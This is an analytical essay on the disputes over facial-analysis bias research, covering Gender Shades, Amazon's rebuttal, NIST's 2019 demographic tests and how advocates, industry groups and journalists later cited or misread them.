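Amazon objected as soon as Raji and Buolamwini's results came out in January 2019. Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at Amazon Web Services (AWS), replied in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He argued that "facial analysis", his term for guessing attributes such as gender, was "completely different" from face recognition in its technology and training data, and that errors in one therefore could not show how accurate the other was. Raji and Buolamwini had invited this objection by stating that they wanted to expose weaknesses in "commercial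 facial recognition products", although they had tested only gender classification.

Wood also complained that they had used an outdated version of Rekognition and had not disclosed any confidence threshold. AWS had run the latest version on more than 12,000 photographs, of 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in the accuracy of gender classification. It had also used face recognition to compare photographs from parliamentary websites with a million other images, and found no false positives at the recommended 99% confidence threshold.

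These tests are hard to assess. Wood did not break down the results for women by ethnicity, although the audits had found the largest errors there. Wood also gave no false negative rate for face recognition, and any algorithm can avoid false positives if its threshold is set high enough. Wood did not describe the people in the million images either, which matters because false matches occur mostly between people of the same sex and ethnicity.

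The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes policies to speed up innovation, took Amazon's side. In its *Note to Press*, ITIF accepted that some gender classifiers had done worse on darker and female faces, but criticised The New York Times and other outlets for presenting this as a fault in face recognition. It added that police had no substantial use for software that guesses gender.

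Buolamwini replied that any system that analyses faces needs testing for bias, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. She pointed out that software had often failed to detect the faces of people of colour. Both tasks depend on detection, but Raji and Buolamwini's audit did not measure it, because they left undetected faces out of their error rates. She also argued that police could use gender labels to narrow a search, that customers might still be running older versions, and that software can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

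Buolamwini had a stronger case on thresholds. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used Rekognition to search mugshots, told the news site Gizmodo that it did not use a confidence threshold. It later said that officers treated the results only as leads.

In spring 2019, researchers published an open letter defending the audit and asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* reported 26 original signatories, including Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS. Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* later reported about 45. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019) quoted their reply to Wood that bias in one system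 is "cause for concern in the other", especially where police use it.

This modest claim gives a reason to test a company's face recognition software after finding errors in its gender classifier, but it does not depend on the two systems making similar errors. It is therefore compatible with the later mugshot experiments, in which gender errors predicted false matches poorly.

In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini (2019) told a congressional committee that gender classifiers had been wrong on up to 47% of women with the darkest skin type, when random guessing would be wrong on 50%. She then noted that face recognition involves "much larger odds" because it may have to compare a face with thousands or millions of others. A larger search does create more chances for a false match, but the error rate of a gender classifier, which chooses between two labels, can't be used to estimate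 how many false matches will occur.

In her testimony, Buolamwini also cited tests of face recognition itself, including a government-backed study that found eleven commercial systems were slower and less accurate on people with darker skin. She asked Congress to halt police adoption of the technology until lawmakers had passed regulations, and argued that governments could abuse face recognition however accurate it became.

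### NIST's comments on the MIT studies

In December 2019, Grother and colleagues wrote that the two MIT studies they cited "did not evaluate face recognition algorithms", a point on which they agreed with Amazon. People had widely cited the results as evidence against such algorithms. Grother and colleagues blamed "a confusion in terminology" and asked anyone reporting bias to state what class of algorithm was involved.

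They nevertheless called the MIT work a "cautionary tale in two respects": demographic group can have a sizeable effect on software that processes photographs of faces, and the quality of that software varies considerably between developers. NIST's results confirmed both points for face recognition. The researchers who had signed the open letter held a similar view.

Part of the disagreement was about terminology. Wood and ITIF treated "facial analysis" and face recognition as separate technologies. Buolamwini had told Congress that recognition was one of a family of facial analysis tasks, and Grother's team also used "face analysis" as the umbrella term. ITIF's slogan, "Facial Analysis Is Not Facial Recognition", makes sense only under the narrower definition of facial analysis, but the tasks are technically distinct under either definition.

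Grother and colleagues also criticised academic papers and news coverage for discussing accuracy without distinguishing false positives from false negatives. They refused to average results across algorithms, saying that doing so would be like averaging the temperatures in Montreal and Miami. They advised operators to find out how their own algorithm performs, since an operator normally uses only one. They warned that statements about face recognition as a whole "will not always be correct".

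### Claims that the findings are the same

Some commentators have presented NIST's results as a repetition of Gender Shades. In Privacy SOS's *New federal government study confirms face surveillance isn’t ready for primetime*, the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote that NIST had found algorithms still had trouble "classifying the faces of darker-skinned women", a problem it credited Buolamwini with discovering. However, NIST had tested neither classification nor skin tone.

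The rest of the ACLU's account was better. It explained one-to-one and one-to-many comparison correctly and reported that Black women had the highest false positive rates in searches, as NIST found for many of the identification algorithms. It also quoted Grother's remark that it is "usually incorrect to make statements across algorithms". However, the ACLU, which was campaigning for a moratorium on government use of face surveillance, went on to call the technology "inherently racially biased". That claim covers all algorithms, and NIST's results do not support it, because some identification algorithms had no detectable differences in false positives.

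Researchers still confuse gender classification, which Gender Shades tested, with face recognition, which NIST tested. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) lists Gender Shades' findings among the harms of face recognition and attributes "37%-83% of misclassifications" to darker-skinned women. That range matches neither their error rates, which were 20.8% to 34.7%, nor their share of each service's errors, which was at least 61%.

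*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) makes a subtler mistake. It says that face recognition systems with one threshold for everybody can have different error rates for different groups, and that Buolamwini and Gebru "demonstrated this" for gender classifiers. It names the task correctly, but Gender Shades involved no similarity scores, so it could not have shown the effect of a shared matching threshold, which the 2019 NIST report did show.

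### NIST as additional evidence

Others have cited NIST as independent support for the broader claim that software that processes faces often works less well for some groups. Together the two studies do support this claim, as long as the writer keeps their results separate. Reuters did so in a report that Carrier Management published in December 2019, explaining that companies had played down earlier findings about guessing gender and that NIST had now found that face matching "struggled across demographics, too".

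MIT Technology Review was less precise when it wrote that NIST's study "confirms these earlier results", which it described only as academic studies of bias in commercial systems. Its article also opened by saying that almost 200 algorithms had performed worse on nonwhite faces. NIST tested 189 algorithms and found differences in most of them, not all, and Black people had the lowest false negative rates in mugshots.

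Harwell's (2019) Washington Post article, *Federal study confirms racial bias of many facial-recognition systems*, said that NIST had confirmed studies with "similarly staggering error rates". The rates were not similar, because Gender Shades found that services mislabelled up to about a third of darker-skinned women, whereas the false match rates in NIST's verification tests were usually well below 1%. The staggering figure in NIST's results was the ratio of error rates between groups.

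Harwell opened by reporting that some systems "misidentified" Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as white men. The factor of 100 comes from NIST, but it applies only to false positives and is near the top of the range. "Misidentified" could also mean false negatives, whose rates differed far less, so a reader could easily conclude that a Black traveller was 100 times as likely to have trouble at a border gate. A false positive there would instead open the gate for someone using another person's passport. Further down, Harwell did explain both errors and reported that some algorithms made few of either.

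Buolamwini told both news organisations that the NIST report was a "comprehensive rebuttal". According to Harwell, she meant a rebuttal of people who doubted that algorithmic bias existed. The report was strong evidence against the view that face recognition had no such problem. But it did not rebut Wood's argument that gender classification is a different task from face recognition, a point Grother's team had accepted.

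The NIST test also could not show whether Amazon's own face recognition was biased, because Amazon had not submitted an algorithm. Grother told Harwell that other companies with cloud-based systems, including Microsoft, had managed to take part, and that the test was still open to Amazon.

Raji and Buolamwini were more careful in a later version of their audit paper. They wrote that NIST had shown the "bias concerns" from Gender Shades also applied to face recognition, which is accurate because they did not say that the error rates applied too. They also warned that a company that improves its gender classifier has not necessarily improved its face recognition.

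The largest gap in Microsoft's gender classifier had shrunk to 1.5 percentage points by August 2018. But Carrier Management reported that in some of NIST's identification results, Microsoft had almost ten times as many false positives for women of colour as for men of colour. A customer who had seen only the improved gender results would not have known about this disparity.

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026), a recent study of image generators, describes Gender Shades accurately and then cites NIST's large differences in false positive rates as a sign that bias is "systemic rather than model-specific". NIST's results support "systemic" if it means widespread, but they contradict "rather than model-specific". Several Chinese algorithms reversed the usual pattern for East Asian faces, and Grother and colleagues described false negative differences as "algorithm-specific".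 Balestrio's own results also differed by model, with Google's image generator mostly producing women from neutral prompts and OpenAI's mostly producing men.

### NIST as a rebuttal

Defenders of face recognition have used NIST's data to argue that critics exaggerated the problem. In January 2020, ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* claimed that the best algorithms were "neither racist nor sexist". ITIF did not mention Gender Shades, and it conceded that most of the algorithms did better on men and on people with "lighter skin tones". NIST had not measured skin tone, so ITIF mixed up the two studies' variables, much as the ACLU had.

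ITIF mainly argued that less accurate algorithms hardly matter because governments should buy only the most accurate ones. This is reasonable advice, and NIST expected more accurate algorithms to have smaller differences between groups. But ITIF also wrote that these differences were "undetectable" in the most accurate identification algorithms. It had analysed ten algorithms from eight developers. NIST named six developers whose identification algorithms had undetectable or stable false positive rates, and only NEC was also among ITIF's eight. Another of the eight, Microsoft, had a nearly tenfold difference between women of colour and men of colour.

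For verification, ITIF selected 17 highly accurate algorithms and began with their false negative rates, which were at most 0.49% for Black women and 0.85% for white men. NIST's main finding, however, concerned false positives. ITIF reported that when the false positive rate was 0.01% for white men, more than half of the algorithms had rates of 0.03% or less for Black men, Asian men and white women. Those rates could still be up to three times the rate for white men, and the comparison left out Black women.

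ITIF's comparison used only American mugshots, but the largest differences appeared between countries of birth. High overall accuracy also did not guarantee similar false positive rates. Imperial College London developed one of ITIF's 17 algorithms and also the algorithm with the fiftyfold difference between Vietnamese and Polish pairs.

The Security Industry Association (SIA) contrasts the two studies most directly. In the July 2026 version of its article, SIA argues that Gender Shades "says nothing about the accuracy of facial recognition technology" and that NIST found "undetectable" differences across racial groups in the leading algorithms. SIA is right about the Gender Shades audit, but it applies "undetectable" to accuracy in general, while NIST used the word only for false positives in some identification algorithms.

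SIA also accuses critics of focusing on the "very lowest performers" while ignoring the best. Critics did often quote the largest ratio, but the Imperial College result shows that large differences were not confined to the worst algorithms. SIA is similarly selective in relying on the best algorithms. Its other objections, that small absolute gaps can produce large ratios and that fraudulent Somali records distorted the data, do not remove the differences either.

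The Security Industry Association credits the article to Jake Parker, its senior director of government relations, and David Ray, an executive at the face recognition company Rank One Computing. Both had a stake in the argument, which doesn't make their figures wrong but is a reason to check which algorithms and errors they chose.

Whatever the motive, SIA's article is misleading when it says that IBM replicated Gender Shades and found an error rate of "3.5%, not 35%", because the two numbers describe different software. When MIT announced the original results in 2018, IBM's Ruchir Puri said, "We have a new model now", according to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. IBM had trained the new model on half a million images and given it a different neural network. The 3.46% error rate on darker-skinned women came from this new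 model, so it does not contradict the 34.7% that Buolamwini and Gebru had measured on the old service. IBM itself presented the change as a nearly tenfold reduction in errors.

The figure was also flattering to the new service. IBM used its own reconstruction of the benchmark and counted only labels that the software gave with at least 99% confidence. Raji and Buolamwini counted every label in August 2018 and found an error rate of 16.97%. Suppose a service labels 100 women and gets 17 wrong, and 30 of the labels, including 15 of the wrong ones, fall below the confidence threshold. Discarding those 30 leaves 2 errors in 70, or 2.9%, but it also leaves 30 women without a label, which may be acceptable in some applications. ITIF had made this point about confidence in 2019, although it wrongly attributed the 16.97% to the original audit.

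*The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition* (Baker, 2022) reached a conclusion similar to SIA's but discussed neither Gender Shades nor NIST's demographic findings. Stewart Baker, a former assistant secretary for policy at the Department of Homeland Security, traced the belief that face recognition is biased to a 2012 study in which the best commercial systems found 94.5% of matches for white people and 88.7% for Black people. He then cited NIST's 2018 accuracy test, in which the best algorithms had error rates below 0.2% in good conditions, and border agency data that used citizenship as a stand-in for race and showed a "negligible" effect.

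This is good evidence that false negatives had become rare, at least with cooperative travellers and good photographs. But an overall accuracy figure can hide differences between groups, and the border checks did not address NIST's finding about false positives. Baker argued that being "difficult to recognize" would not lead to more false arrests. That is true of false negatives, but false positives can lead to false arrests, and many identification algorithms produced them more often for Black women.

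Baker's remedy was to have an officer check each match by eye. This would catch some errors, but Grother and colleagues cited research in which people were often poor at comparing unfamiliar faces, even without time pressure, and their performance varied with their own race and sex and those of the person in the photograph.
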